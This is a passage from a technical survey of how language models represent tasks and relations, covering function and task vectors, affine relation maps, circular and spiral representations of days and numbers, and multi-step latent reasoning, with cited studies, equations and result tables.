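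Antonyms also suggest that a function vector isn't just a fixed offset between words. The same offset would have to lead from "hot" to "cold" and from "cold" back to "hot", which is possible only if it is zero. Yet with the function vector for antonyms, GPT-J gave the right answer 48.2% of the time.

A small example shows how later layers make this possible. Suppose the first coordinate of a hidden state, x, is 1 for "hot" and −1 for "cold", and the second, t, is normally 0. A later feedforward part adds this amount to x:

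−2 max(0, x + t − 1) + 2 max(0, −x + t − 1)

When t is 0, both terms are 0 and the word stays the same. If we add the vector (0, 1), t becomes 1. The layer then adds −2 to x for "hot" and +2 for "cold", which turns each word into the other. The vector turns on an operation that the layer's weights already contain.

Todd and colleagues also checked whether function vectors simply make certain words more likely. When they decoded the vector for capitals with the unembedding, the top words were Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid. They constructed new vectors that gave almost the same probabilities to the top 100 words. The new vector for capitals reached 58.1% accuracy, compared with 83.2% for the original, and the new vector for antonyms reached only 4.8%. Making city names more likely in general may therefore explain part of the effect for capitals, but making particular words more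 likely explains very little of the effect for antonyms.

These experiments support the intervention claim about linear directions described earlier. They do not show that the offsets from countries to capitals are parallel. Whether the vector works in prompts unlike those it came from and whether vectors for two tasks can be added together are separate questions.

### How single examples add up

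Todd's vectors are averages over many prompts. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, asked how a model forms such a vector within one prompt. They blocked the last token's attention to all examples but one and summed the outputs of the function-vector heads. Doing this for each of n examples gave n vectors. They then fitted a weighted sum of these to the vector from the full prompt:

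v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

The weights depend only on an example's position and are shared across a batch of prompts. In the main tests, the weighted sum of the examples' vectors had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the real vector and explained at least 87.5% of its variation. Wang and colleagues report that this result held up against a null model, which matters because all examples in a prompt show the same task, so one would expect their vectors to be similar to the real one anyway. When they added the reconstructed vector to prompts without examples, it also recovered most of the real vector's effect.

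Some examples reveal more about the task than others. "Put → put" could illustrate either the past tense or copying, while "go → went" rules out copying. Wang and colleagues wrote prompts in which about two thirds of the examples were ambiguous. In one past-tense task, three of the ten examples were unambiguous. When the team prevented information from passing between examples, these three received 32% of the heads' attention to examples, close to their 30% share of the list. When each example could attend to earlier ones, as in the normal model, they received 61%. Further patching showed that this shift in attention was the most consistent reason the resulting vectors worked better. The information the heads copied from each example also changed, which sometimes helped and sometimes did harm.

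### A blend that acts as one example

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) propose in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* that an injected task vector acts like a single example made by blending the examples in the original prompt. They derive this for a simplified transformer without softmax or feedforward layers, trained to infer a random matrix from pairs of inputs and outputs. In this model, the arrow token between an input and its output comes to hold a weighted sum of all the examples.

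The theory implies a limit. Let x̄ be the blend of the example inputs and ȳ the blend of the outputs. With only this one example to go on, the simplified model's prediction for a new input x is, up to a constant,

ȳ (x̄ · x)

The dot product is a number, so every prediction is a multiple of ȳ, which means the model applies a matrix of rank one. If such a matrix turns x into y and also y into x, both must be multiples of ȳ, so y = cx and x = cy for some number c. Then c² = 1, so y is either x or −x. Dong and colleagues therefore predicted that task vectors would fail on tasks that run in both directions, except for copying and opposites.

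They tested this on Llama-7B with prompts such as "a → A, B → b, c → C". Each input has one correct answer, but the model has to change lowercase letters to uppercase and uppercase letters to lowercase.

| Two-way task | Ten examples in the prompt | Task vector |
|---|---|---|
| Upper and lower case | 100% | 55% |
| English and French | 54% | 35% |
| Present and "-ing" form | 80% | 41% |
| Singular and plural | 76% | 51% |
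| Antonyms | 83% | 73% |
| Copying letters | 100% | 98% |

Task vectors did far better when the task ran in only one direction, scoring 91% from lower to upper case and 99% from upper to lower. In the two-way version, the model still produced the right letter but could not determine which case to use.

The pattern fits the prediction, but the derivation also rules out ordinary one-way tasks, which task vectors can handle. If every output had to lie along ȳ, one task vector could not give both Athens and Beijing as answers, because their vectors point in different directions. Even copying a whole alphabet takes more than a rank-one matrix. A pretrained model must therefore use the vector in some way that the simplified model lacks, perhaps by switching on an operation in its later layers, as in the "hot" and "cold" example. The failures may also have a simpler cause. When the examples are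 in the prompt, a model can read the new input before choosing which way to map it, but a vector taken from an earlier prompt may encode the mapping direction that suited a different input.

A task vector treated as a single example is a blend of many, and it can evidently carry much more information than an ordinary example. In Llama-13B, a task vector scored 85% on changes of word form without any examples, while one real example gave 56%. When Dong and colleagues put a different task vector at every arrow in a prompt with one to four examples, accuracy on two-way tasks rose by only 1.3 to 2.1 percentage points compared with a single vector.

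### Vectors that form just before the answer

In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) found that Google's Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters build up their representation of a task unevenly as they read more examples. Their prompts marked each question with "Q:" and each answer with "A:". They copied hidden states from several of these marks to the same places in prompts without examples.

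The hidden state of the colon just before the answer usually made the model perform the task. On most tasks, the states of the other marks had almost no effect. But a linear classifier could tell which of 14 tasks the prompt showed from the state of nearly any of these marks. Tiwari and colleagues had found a similar gap between what a classifier can read and what affects the answer. However, when Li and colleagues moved the state of the colon after "Q" to the position just before the answer, this partly restored the task.

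As the number of examples grew, accuracy with the vector rose roughly in step with accuracy from the examples themselves on 12 of the 14 tasks. The exceptions were counting colours and counting fruit in a list of three words. On these tasks, the models kept less than half of their normal accuracy even with vectors from prompts with 32 examples. Counting may require the model to track intermediate results, which a single vector at one position might not provide.

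The effect also tended to fade in longer answers. On tasks that mixed operations, such as giving the antonym of one word and then applying a different operation to the next, the vector mostly supported only the first output. The models seem to form a new vector for each part just before producing it, at the comma between answers. But inserting vectors at the commas alone did not restore the later parts, so the information is probably spread over several positions.

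### Scaling as well as shifting

A fixed vector may also miss part of what examples do to a model. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, start from the fact that a head's attention weights always add up to 1. If a head gives 70% of its attention to the examples, only 30% remains for the rest of the prompt. The head's output is then 0.3 times what it would be if it ignored the examples, plus a vector that comes from the examples. In general,

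u = w u′ + b

Here u is the head's output, u′ is its output when it cannot attend to the examples, w is the share of attention left for the rest of the prompt, and b is the contribution of the examples. This affine map scales u′ and then shifts it, while adding a function vector gives only a shift.

The equation is exact for any attention pattern, so it isn't evidence about how a particular model works. Xiong and colleagues report that w and b stay similar when the question changes, which the equation doesn't guarantee. They averaged w and b over several questions and applied the averages to prompts without examples, a method they call a task operator. Because w multiplies the current output, the change still depends on the new input even though w and b are fixed.

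Xiong and colleagues compared task operators with four earlier methods, including task vectors and function vectors, on Qwen3 and Llama 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Task vectors recovered much of the benefit of examples in translation, changes of word form and converting text to upper case. Fixed vectors failed on harder problems that require multi-step reasoning, and task operators did best overall. Scaling may not be the only reason, because a task operator changes every layer and many token positions. Xiong and colleagues found that the important positions and layers vary from task to task, which puts any method that uses a fixed location at a disadvantage.

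### Training and mixing function vectors

Another way to get a better vector is to train it. In *Relational Knowledge Distillation Using Fine-Tuned Function Vectors*, Kang, Wu and Lu (2026) started with vectors made by Todd's method and adjusted the numbers in them to make the correct answers more likely, while keeping the model's weights fixed. About 20 word pairs were enough for some relations, and they used ten pairs for each of 79 relations from the SemEval collection.

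On simple tasks without examples, the trained vectors raised GPT-J's accuracy from 54.1% with the original function vectors to 87.2%, and that of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from 65.9% to 90.0%. On the SemEval relations, which include abstract links such as cause and effect, GPT-J had the expected word among its top five answers 60.8% of the time, up from 30.2%. As with other steering vectors, these gains show what a vector can trigger but don't establish how the model normally represents a relation. Starting the training from random numbers also worked, but generally less well than starting from a function vector.

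Kang and colleagues then mixed the trained vectors to solve analogies whose relation was not in their collection. To answer "blindness is to sight as poverty is to what?", they added each of 118 relation vectors to the model in turn and checked how likely it was to complete "blindness" with "sight". They gave more weight to relations that made this likely, and adjusted the weights with an affine map trained on 2,430 other analogies. They then added the weighted sum of the vectors to the model for the question about poverty.

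The harder tests were 40 analogies between distant subjects, like the one about blindness and poverty, and 374 questions from the SAT (an American college entrance exam) and its preparation materials. The model had to produce the missing word itself and got credit if that word was among its top five answers.

| Model | Distant analogies | With mixed vector | SAT questions | With mixed vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
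| GPT-2 Medium | 22.5% | 44.5% | 19.8% | 28.6% |
| GPT-J | 42.5% | 61.0% | 33.4% | 49.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 60.0% | 74.5% | 51.9% | 56.3% |

The gains are large for GPT-J, but some of the others are uncertain. Llama-2's results on the SAT questions had a standard deviation of 9.2 percentage points across five runs, about twice the average gain. Much of the improvement depended on training the vectors first. When Kang and colleagues mixed the original function vectors in the same way, GPT-J reached only 50.5% on the distant analogies and 36.7% on the SAT questions. On 40 easier analogies within a single subject, such as "furnace is to coal as woodstove is to wood", mixing the trained vectors raised GPT-J's accuracy from 75% to 78% but lowered Llama-2's from 77.5% to 74.5%.

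## Which relations cannot be a single direction?

One fixed offset between word vectors can't handle antonyms, relations in which several inputs share an answer, or relations in which applying the relation repeatedly leads back to the starting word. A function vector can handle antonyms because later layers process it further.

### Three short proofs

Let r be the vector that carries out the relation when added.

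If adding a vector r to any word's embedding gives the embedding of its opposite, then adding r twice takes hot back to hot, so 2r = 0 and r = 0.

If two inputs share an output, as Austria and Germany share German, then a single direction r must satisfy both Austria + r = German and Germany + r = German. Subtracting r from both equations gives Austria = Germany.

If adding a vector r takes each day of the week to the next, then adding it seven times takes Monday back to Monday. So 7r = 0, and therefore r = 0.

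In practice, opposites and many-to-one relations failed the parallelogram test in Llama-2 even after Feucht, Wallace and Bau had filtered the hidden states.

The proofs concern exact equality, while the parallelogram test only requires the right word to be the nearest. Two inputs with the same output can both pass if they are close together relative to the distances between outputs, which may be why word vectors did fairly well at matching cities to states in Linzen's tests. Opposites fail even this looser test if the same vector r must work both ways. For hot + r to be nearer to cold than to hot, r must have a positive dot product with the offset from hot to cold. Getting from cold back to hot requires a positive dot product with the reverse offset, and no vector can satisfy both conditions. Weekdays fail for the same reason, because r would need a positive dot product with each of the seven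 offsets from one day to the next, and those offsets sum to zero.

The first and third proofs also assume that a word has the same vector as an input and as an output, which need not be true in a transformer. The many-to-one proof does not need this assumption.

An affine map can handle all three cases because it multiplies by a matrix as well as adding a vector. If hot is at (1, 2) and cold is at (−1, 2), multiplying the first coordinate by −1 swaps them. A matrix can send Austria and Germany to the same point by setting the coordinates in which they differ to zero. For weekdays, a rotation by 360/7 degrees moves each day to the next and returns to Monday after seven steps.

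### Days on a circle

Joshua Engels and colleagues found such circles in language models (*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, 2024). They used prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is", and examined the hidden states of the day or month. In many layers, the days or months formed a circle in the plane of the two directions along which these states varied most. On an evenly spaced circle of weekdays, the steps from Monday to Tuesday and from Tuesday to Wednesday have a cosine similarity of only 0.62.

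Rotating along the circle would be a natural way for a model to answer these questions, and Engels and colleagues argued that models do use the circles for such tasks. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it can't do the tasks.

Llama-3.1-8B can answer questions about months, but it seems to use ordinary addition. According to *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), the model works out "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. When the researchers copied the part of the hidden state that holds the sum from "6+8=" into questions about months, the model answered "February" about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. When they copied in the other direction, from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, the model gave the predicted number, or that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases. It never answered with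 a month.

The timing is also evidence against rotation. The model combines the month and the number in layer 18, but a probe could not reliably find a circle at the last token until layers 22 to 25. In layer 18, 28 feedforward neurons do most of the adding for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. Switching them off lowered accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%. These results all come from one model, tested only on counting forwards.

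*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested whether the points between two days on the circle represent anything. Engels and colleagues had found that "early" or "late" in a prompt shifts a day slightly towards its neighbour, which suggested the circle might also represent the time of day. In Llama-3.1-8B, clock times shifted a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size to those from clock times.

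The team then used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the hidden state of "Wednesday" halfway to a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A step of the same length along the difference between "late" and "early" prompts, a direction outside the plane of the circle, changed it by one to two hours. So time of day behaves like a direction here, while the days are more like seven separate points.

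The text before a weekday moves the whole circle, mostly by a translation. Gupta and colleagues took web page excerpts ending in a weekday and replaced that day with each of the other six. The seven hidden states kept roughly the same arrangement in every context, but their common centre moved. Subtracting each context's centre reduced the scatter of each day's states from 0.65 to 0.23 times the circle's radius. A relation can therefore need a rotation within a set of words even though context shifts the whole set by a common offset.

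### Numbers on a spiral

Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found in 2025 that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3-8B place numbers on a spiral. Lee and colleagues list this among their counterexamples to the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, together with a spiral for the periodic table in Llama-3-70B. A spiral combines a circle with a straight line. In the simplest case, the number n is at

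(cos(360° · n/T), sin(360° · n/T), cn)

where T is the number of steps in a full turn and c is the distance that each step covers along the line. Adding 1 rotates the first two coordinates and increases the third by c. This is an affine map but not a translation. Adding T completes a full turn, so only the movement along the line remains, and that is a translation.

Feucht and colleagues found several such circles in Llama-3.1-8B, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Since 100 is a multiple of every period, a constant vector could add 100 to any number on such a spiral, but none could add 1. This also fits the stray answers that were 100 too high, because numbers such as 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model does not represent the hundreds when it works with months.

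### A matrix and a vector for each relation

When a translation isn't enough, the next simplest option is an affine map for each relation. In "Miles Davis plays the", let s be the hidden state of "Davis" in a middle layer and o the final hidden state from which the model predicts "trumpet". The layers in between apply a complicated function, o = F(s). Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether a single affine map, o ≈ Ws + b, can replace F for every musician.

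They calculated W from the slopes of F instead of training it. These slopes form the Jacobian of F, a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes with input j. In one dimension, the Jacobian is the slope of a curve. If F(s) = s², the tangent line is 6s − 9 at s = 3, where the slope is 6, and 10s − 25 at s = 5. The average of the two lines, 8s − 17, gives 15 at s = 4, close to the true value of 16, but 63 at s = 10, where the true value is 100.

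Hernandez and colleagues averaged the Jacobians and constants from eight subjects of a relation. If F's Jacobian changes a lot from one subject to another, the average will fit new subjects poorly.

The slopes were too small in practice, probably because the model rescales its vectors along the way. The team therefore multiplied W by a constant β, which was 2.25 for GPT-J. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, write a version of the map that makes the role of β clearer:

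o ≈ average over i of [ F(sᵢ) + β Jᵢ (s − sᵢ) ]

Here sᵢ is an example subject and Jᵢ is the Jacobian at that subject. The first term is the same for every new subject s. When β is too small, this term dominates and the map gives much the same answer for every subject.

Faithfulness measures whether a map reproduces the model's answers, even when they are wrong. If a model outputs Sydney as the capital of Australia, a faithful map must too. Hernandez and colleagues tested only facts that the model got right, so in their results a map that matches the model is also correct. Rohweder and colleagues also kept the model's wrong answers.

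In GPT-J, the affine maps were more than 60% faithful for almost half of 47 relations. Adding a constant vector to the subject representation s was much less faithful. For companies and their chief executives, no method was more than 6% faithful, even though GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies. The model must compute these names in a way that an affine map doesn't capture.

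Researchers can also use the maps to change the model's answers. To make it predict "guitar" for Miles Davis, they invert the map to find the required change in the hidden state s, then apply it. Hernandez and colleagues call the success rate of such edits causality. Across relations in GPT-J, causality had a correlation of 0.84 with faithfulness and was usually higher.

In another test, the team prompted GPT-J with a repeated false statement, such as "The capital of England is Oslo", to make the model repeat it. The model was then right only 2% of the time, but applying the relation's map to the subject's hidden state gave the true answer 54% of the time. The hidden state often still contained the correct fact, even though the model's output contradicted it.

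The poor results for translation, which adds a common offset, are weaker evidence against such offsets than they may seem. The translation had to map a middle layer to the final one, and these layers may store the same information in different directions. If so, every relation would need a matrix just to change layers. The filtered offsets for capitals matched well within a single layer, which shows that the change of layer matters.

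### Changing the form of a word

In *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, Xia and Kalita (2025) separated the two parts of the affine map and tested GPT-J on word pairs from the BATS analogy set.

| Relations in GPT-J | Matrix alone | Matrix and vector |
|---|---|---|
| 14 relations between word forms | 90% | 95% |
| Other relations | 40% | 61% |

For word forms, such as singular and plural, the matrix alone was nearly enough, and adding only a vector did not work. The difference between relations was even clearer in Llama-7b. For the colours of things, tested in several languages, the matrix alone was 19% faithful, an added vector alone 45%, and the full map 70%. Perhaps the vector mainly makes colour words more likely, while the matrix selects the right one.

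These results seem to contradict earlier findings that word forms had some of the most regular offsets. But here too the map spans many layers, and a changed word form keeps most of the original word's content, so the matrix may mostly be carrying that content across the layers.

The scoring method may also inflate the maps' results. These studies compare only the first token of the answer, and a word and its inflected form often start with the same token, so a map could get credit for copying the input. Xia and Kalita checked for this and report that their maps preferred the correct forms to bare stems, with complete words among the outputs. But Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) did find a copying effect in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*. A map for the first letter of a word also worked well for superlatives, probably because many superlatives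 begin with the same token as the adjective.

### From capitals to fathers

Rohweder and colleagues fitted maps for 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B. Their results range from nearly perfect to almost useless:

| Relation | Average number of subjects per answer | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Athlete to sport | 63.6 | 95% |
| Landmark to continent | 189.4 | 92% |
| Person to native language | 30.6 | 92% |
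| Country to capital | 1.0 | 87.5% |
| Landmark to country | 9.2 | 80% |
| Person to university | 1.3 | 59% |
| Star to constellation | 11.7 | 47% |
| Country to currency | 1.3 | 40% |
| Person to father | 1.0 | 7.5% |
| Company to chief executive | 1.0 | 5% |

No exact translation can map athletes to their sports, since about 64 athletes share each answer, but the relation is one of the easiest for an affine map. Relations with few possible answers are generally easier for such a map, because it can succeed without much information about the subject. The figure for continents is especially easy to reach, since 74% of the answers in the dataset are Antarctica.

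The 87.5% for capitals means 21 matches out of 24 countries, and those 24 include the countries used as examples in the prompt and those used to fit the map. For each relation, the team also tried six layers with six values of β and kept the combination that did best on the same subjects they used to report the score. They acknowledge that the results therefore don't show how well the maps would do on separate test data. This selection probably inflates the scores most for relations with few subjects.

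A different problem is that a map can match the model's first token without capturing the relation. For 54 of the 91 people in the university relation, the model's answer starts with "University", which reveals almost nothing about where they studied. A map that always answered "University" would score 59%, the same as the fitted map. For the birth and election years of presidents, faithfulness was initially 100% because the model and the map both produced a space before the number. Moving the space into the prompt lowered the scores to 74% and 79%.

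### How often the training text mentions a fact

The training text explains part of this range. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) counted how often the subjects and answers of 24 relations appeared together in the training data of three models. They measured the maps by causality rather than faithfulness, because faithfulness can be misleadingly high when a model gives the same answer to almost every prompt, as it may early in training.

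In OLMo-7B, causality had a correlation of 0.82 with the number of times subject and answer occurred together, and a weaker one with the number of times either occurred on its own. Causality averaged above 0.9 once the pairs in a relation had occurred together about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in the smaller OLMo-1B. In tests on versions of the two OLMo models saved at different points in training, relations that had passed the threshold early already had good maps.

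A model is usually more accurate on frequent facts, but high accuracy does not guarantee high causality. When given worked examples, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but causality was only 44%. A star and its constellation occurred together only about 21 times on average. The model had evidently learned these facts without storing them in a form that one affine map could capture.

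This resembles the theories of word2vec, in which counts of neighbouring words produce the parallelograms. However, Merullo's thresholds depend on the size of the counts rather than the pattern those theories rely on. The study also compared relations in existing data without changing how often facts appeared, so it can't establish that frequency causes the better maps.

In OLMo-3-7B, Rohweder and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.46 between faithfulness and how often the subject and answer appear in the same document. This suggests that frequency leaves much of the variation in faithfulness unexplained. It doesn't refute the higher figure, because the two results used different models, measures of success and ways of counting.

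### Predicting the result without the relation

Rohweder and colleagues propose that an affine map works when the answer is already prominent in the subject's hidden state, before the prompt asks for anything specific. To test this for France, they used the prompt "France is known for" and repeated it with eight other countries. They took the difference between the hidden states of France and each other country, multiplied it by that country's Jacobian, and averaged the results. Applying the unembedding to this average gives a ranked list of tokens that the model associates with France in particular.

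They then checked where the model's answer to a real question, such as "What is the capital of France?", ranked in this list. They made the ranking without any prompts about capitals or a list of capitals. Across the 28 relations, the answer's typical rank predicted the faithfulness of the relation's own map, with a correlation of 0.7355. Accounting for the number of subjects per answer raised the correlation to 0.757.

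A separate check gives the idea some support. The team let the model write freely about each subject and counted how often the correct answer came up. Across 14 relations, that frequency had a correlation of 0.57 with how often the answer was among the top five tokens in their ranking. A city's country appeared in 96% of cases, and a person's father in 11%.

The main correlation is sensitive to experimental details. It would have been 0.416 instead of 0.7355 with the faulty scores for the two relations involving years. Across seven models, it ranged from 0.43 to 0.74, and four of these models needed a line break before the prompt. For Qwen3-8B, the line break alone raised the correlation from 0.34 to 0.66. The simpler logit lens predicted faithfulness better than this method in Qwen3-8B and GPT-J.

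The method is also much worse at predicting single facts. Within a relation, the median correlation between an answer's rank in the list and its rank under the relation's map was only 0.235. One reason is that the list for one person can include words associated with someone who has a similar name. For the actor Barry Sobel, the list included "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which seem to come from Henry Sobel, a Brazilian rabbi.

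### What the maps have in common

If the answer is already in the subject's hidden state, maps for different relations might overlap in much of what they compute. Christ and colleagues tested this by applying each map to the subjects of every other relation. Several maps worked well on relations they were not made for. For example, the maps for the gender associated with an occupation, with a university degree and with a personal characteristic were largely interchangeable. Such maps seem to extract a broad property, like gender or country, instead of one specific relation.

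Christ and colleagues also compressed the maps for all 47 relations in GPT-J. Stored separately, the matrices contain about 788 million numbers. A shared model with fewer than a million did better on the facts it was trained on, but the gains on new subjects were modest. On a larger set of 79 relations, the compressed maps were correct 42% of the time, compared with 30% from always guessing a relation's most common answer. They scored their maps against the true answers, so these percentages are not directly comparable with those of Hernandez or Rohweder.

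An experiment by Rohweder and colleagues indicates what the matrix and the vector each contribute. They chose 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city and for which OLMo-3-7B knew both. They then combined the vector from one relation's map with the matrix from the other's:

| Answer wanted | Number of subjects | Own matrix | Other relation's matrix | Vector alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
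| Capital | 22 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Athlete's position | 24 | 19 | 21 | 7 |
| Athlete's sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | 6 |

The vector mostly determined which relation the combined map computed, while the matrix supplied information about the subject. If two relations shared a matrix, their outputs would differ by the same vector for every subject, so a translation would take the answer to one question to the answer to the other. However, the evidence covers only two pairs of similar relations, and the maps were right for only about half of the countries even before they were combined.

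### Layers, models and phrasing

The same relation can look linear in one layer and not in another. For athletes and their sports, Hernandez's linear maps worked from layer 7 to layer 17 of GPT-J and then failed abruptly. When the prompt gave only names and sports, without "plays the sport of" between them, the maps kept improving in later layers. In that prompt the sport comes directly after the name, so the later layers have to predict it at that position. With the longer prompt, they may replace the information about the athlete with a prediction of the next word, "plays".

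In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on two models to predict, from a sentence's hidden state, how the model would answer a question about the sentence as a whole. When the question was which language the sentence was in, the probe's agreement with the model (1 is perfect) was 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B but only 0.62 for Gemma-2-2B. Probes for language and tense already worked well in early layers, while probes for whether a statement is true worked best in middle layers.

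Phrasing also affected agreement. Asking the language question in Italian instead of English lowered agreement by 6.7 percentage points in Llama. In Gemma, Italian and Spanish versions lowered it by an average of 12.5 points.

Maps made from Jacobians scored close to the trained probes only on truth. The probes did clearly better on everything else, so a low score for such a map doesn't prove that the information isn't linear. However, the probes had an easier task, because they were trained on thousands of sentences and had at most 20 possible answers, while Hernandez's maps are built from eight examples and have the whole vocabulary as possible answers.

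### A sum of answers inside the subject

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of how a subject's vector could already contain the answers to questions about that subject. In its simplified transformer, the embedding of a person is a sum of vectors for that person's birthplace, occupation, language and so on. The relation in the prompt then selects one of them.

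Suppose the first two coordinates of a person's vector stand for birth in London or Paris, and the last two for work as a painter or a physicist. A physicist born in London has the vector (1, 0, 0, 1). If the relation "born in" adds (0, 0, −1, −1), the result is (1, 0, −1, 0). A feedforward layer that sets negative numbers to zero leaves (1, 0, 0, 0), which is the vector for London.

Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the number of dimensions this requires grows with the number of relations times the logarithm of the number of subjects. Doubling the number of subjects adds only a fixed number of dimensions per relation. Small transformers trained on random facts learned similar solutions. The team then gave the subjects new embeddings that encoded entirely different facts and left the rest of the trained model unchanged. The model answered many questions about the new facts without further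 training, so its feedforward part had learned to select answers rather than just memorising the old ones.

When the vectors had too few dimensions, most wrong answers were facts about the right subject that answered a different question, such as a person's occupation instead of their birthplace. One would expect this if the answers overlap in one vector.

The evidence from pretrained models is weaker. Linear probes on the hidden states of three models ranked the right answer first for 53% to 55% of known facts, compared with 14% to 18% for always giving the most common answer. They did best about three quarters of the way through the models. This shows that the answers can be read from the subject, but it doesn't show that the models select them in the way the theory describes.

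### Does linearity belong to the relation or to the subject?

Some relations cannot be represented by a translation, whatever the training data. For example, no single non-zero offset can map "hot" to "cold" and also "cold" to "hot". An affine map does not have these limits, and in Ravfogel's theory it can represent even opposites. The vector for "hot" could contain a separate part that represents "cold", and the vector for "cold" a part that represents "hot". A single matrix could then extract that part from either vector.

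Whether an affine map works then depends on whether the subject's hidden state contains the answer in the same form for all subjects. The results of Rohweder and colleagues support this view, as does another test by Hernandez and colleagues. In that test, maps from the subject's input embedding did much worse than maps from a middle layer, after the model had added more information about the subject.

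But the relation still matters. Native languages and fathers are both relations about people, yet the maps are 92% faithful for native languages and 7.5% faithful for fathers. Rohweder's method also underestimates faithfulness for relations with few possible answers and overestimates it for ones where nearly every subject has a different answer. A hidden state might contain only a faint hint of the answer, which could be enough to choose between a few languages but not between hundreds of fathers' names. Testing this would require training models on data that varies how often a relation appears while keeping its number of possible answers the same.

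## When a question chains two relations, does the model work out the middle step?

To say when the director of *Cape Fear* was born, most people would first recall Martin Scorsese and then his birth year, 1942. If f takes a film to its director and g takes a person to their birth year, the answer is g(f(*Cape Fear*)). A language model that answers immediately may also work out the director first, or it may have learned a direct link from the film to the year.

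If the two relations are translations, a model could answer with or without working out the middle step. If adding r takes every film to its director and adding s takes every director to their birth year, then adding r + s takes every film directly to its director's birth year. The sum is also a constant vector, so a model that has it doesn't need to work out the director first.

### Knowing both facts is not enough

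Ofir Press and colleagues found in 2022 that GPT-3 models often answered two questions correctly but got the question combining them wrong. They defined the compositionality gap as the share of combined questions a model gets wrong, out of those whose parts it answers correctly. If a model correctly gives the directors of 100 films and the birth years of all those directors, but is right for only 60 of the films when asked when the film's director was born, the gap is 40%.

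*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) measured the gap on newer models with 18 tasks. Some chained facts, such as landmark to country to capital. Others took the antonym of a word and translated it, or added 100 to a number and doubled the result. Each prompt contained ten randomly chosen worked examples and a new question. In the film task, the examples gave only titles and years, so the model had to infer that each year was the director's birth year.

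Llama 3 with 3 billion parameters failed on between 20% and 100% of the chains whose steps it knew, depending on the task. To compare models, Khandelwal and Pavlick averaged over four of the tasks:

| Model | Gap | Compared with | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion parameters | 72% | Llama 3, 405 billion | 39% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion parameters | 74% | OLMo 2, 32 billion | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% | DeepSeek-R1 | 31% |
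| GPT-4o | 49% | o4-mini | 18% |

Increasing model size narrowed the gap less and less, and the gap did not shrink at all between the Llama 3 models with 70 and 405 billion parameters. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini had smaller gaps, but they are reasoning models and could write up to 2,000 tokens before answering. Their results are therefore not evidence that they combine facts better without writing down the middle step.

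Part of the gap arises because the model has to infer the task. When the prompt also contained an instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", the gap shrank faster as models got larger, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 nearly closed it. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave models examples of two operations, such as replacing words with their opposites and swapping their order, along with examples of both together. Adding more examples of the single operations usually lowered accuracy on the combined task, because the models often carried out only one of the two.

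Small models also sometimes fail when the question spells out the chain. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters on 20 chains. They knew nearly all the individual facts but solved only 11 to 14 of the chains. A typical mistake was to stop at the middle answer, for example giving "Denmark" as the capital of Hamlet's country.

### Longer chains in newer models

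The larger models in the table are no longer current, and newer ones can answer much longer chains without writing anything first. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt asked questions such as "Which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died?" He combined unrelated facts and chose questions so that always guessing the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time.

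| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

All the models were at or near chance on four-step questions. The figures for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts that listed the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. These numbers contain no information about the answer, but they give the model extra token positions for computation. Without them, two-step accuracy was 17% for Opus 4 and 46% for Gemini 3 Pro.

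OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra goes further, according to Subramani, in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*. Four of Subramani's 24 prompts ask for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the one whose name Belgrade's airport carries. The first prompt names Belgrade, and each of the others describes the previous starting point instead of naming it:

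| Starting point in the question | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 30% | 100% |
| The last capital down the Danube | 0% | 70% |
| The last capital down the longest river through Ulm | 4% | 62% |
| The same, with Ulm as "the birth city of Albert Einstein" | 0% | 20% |

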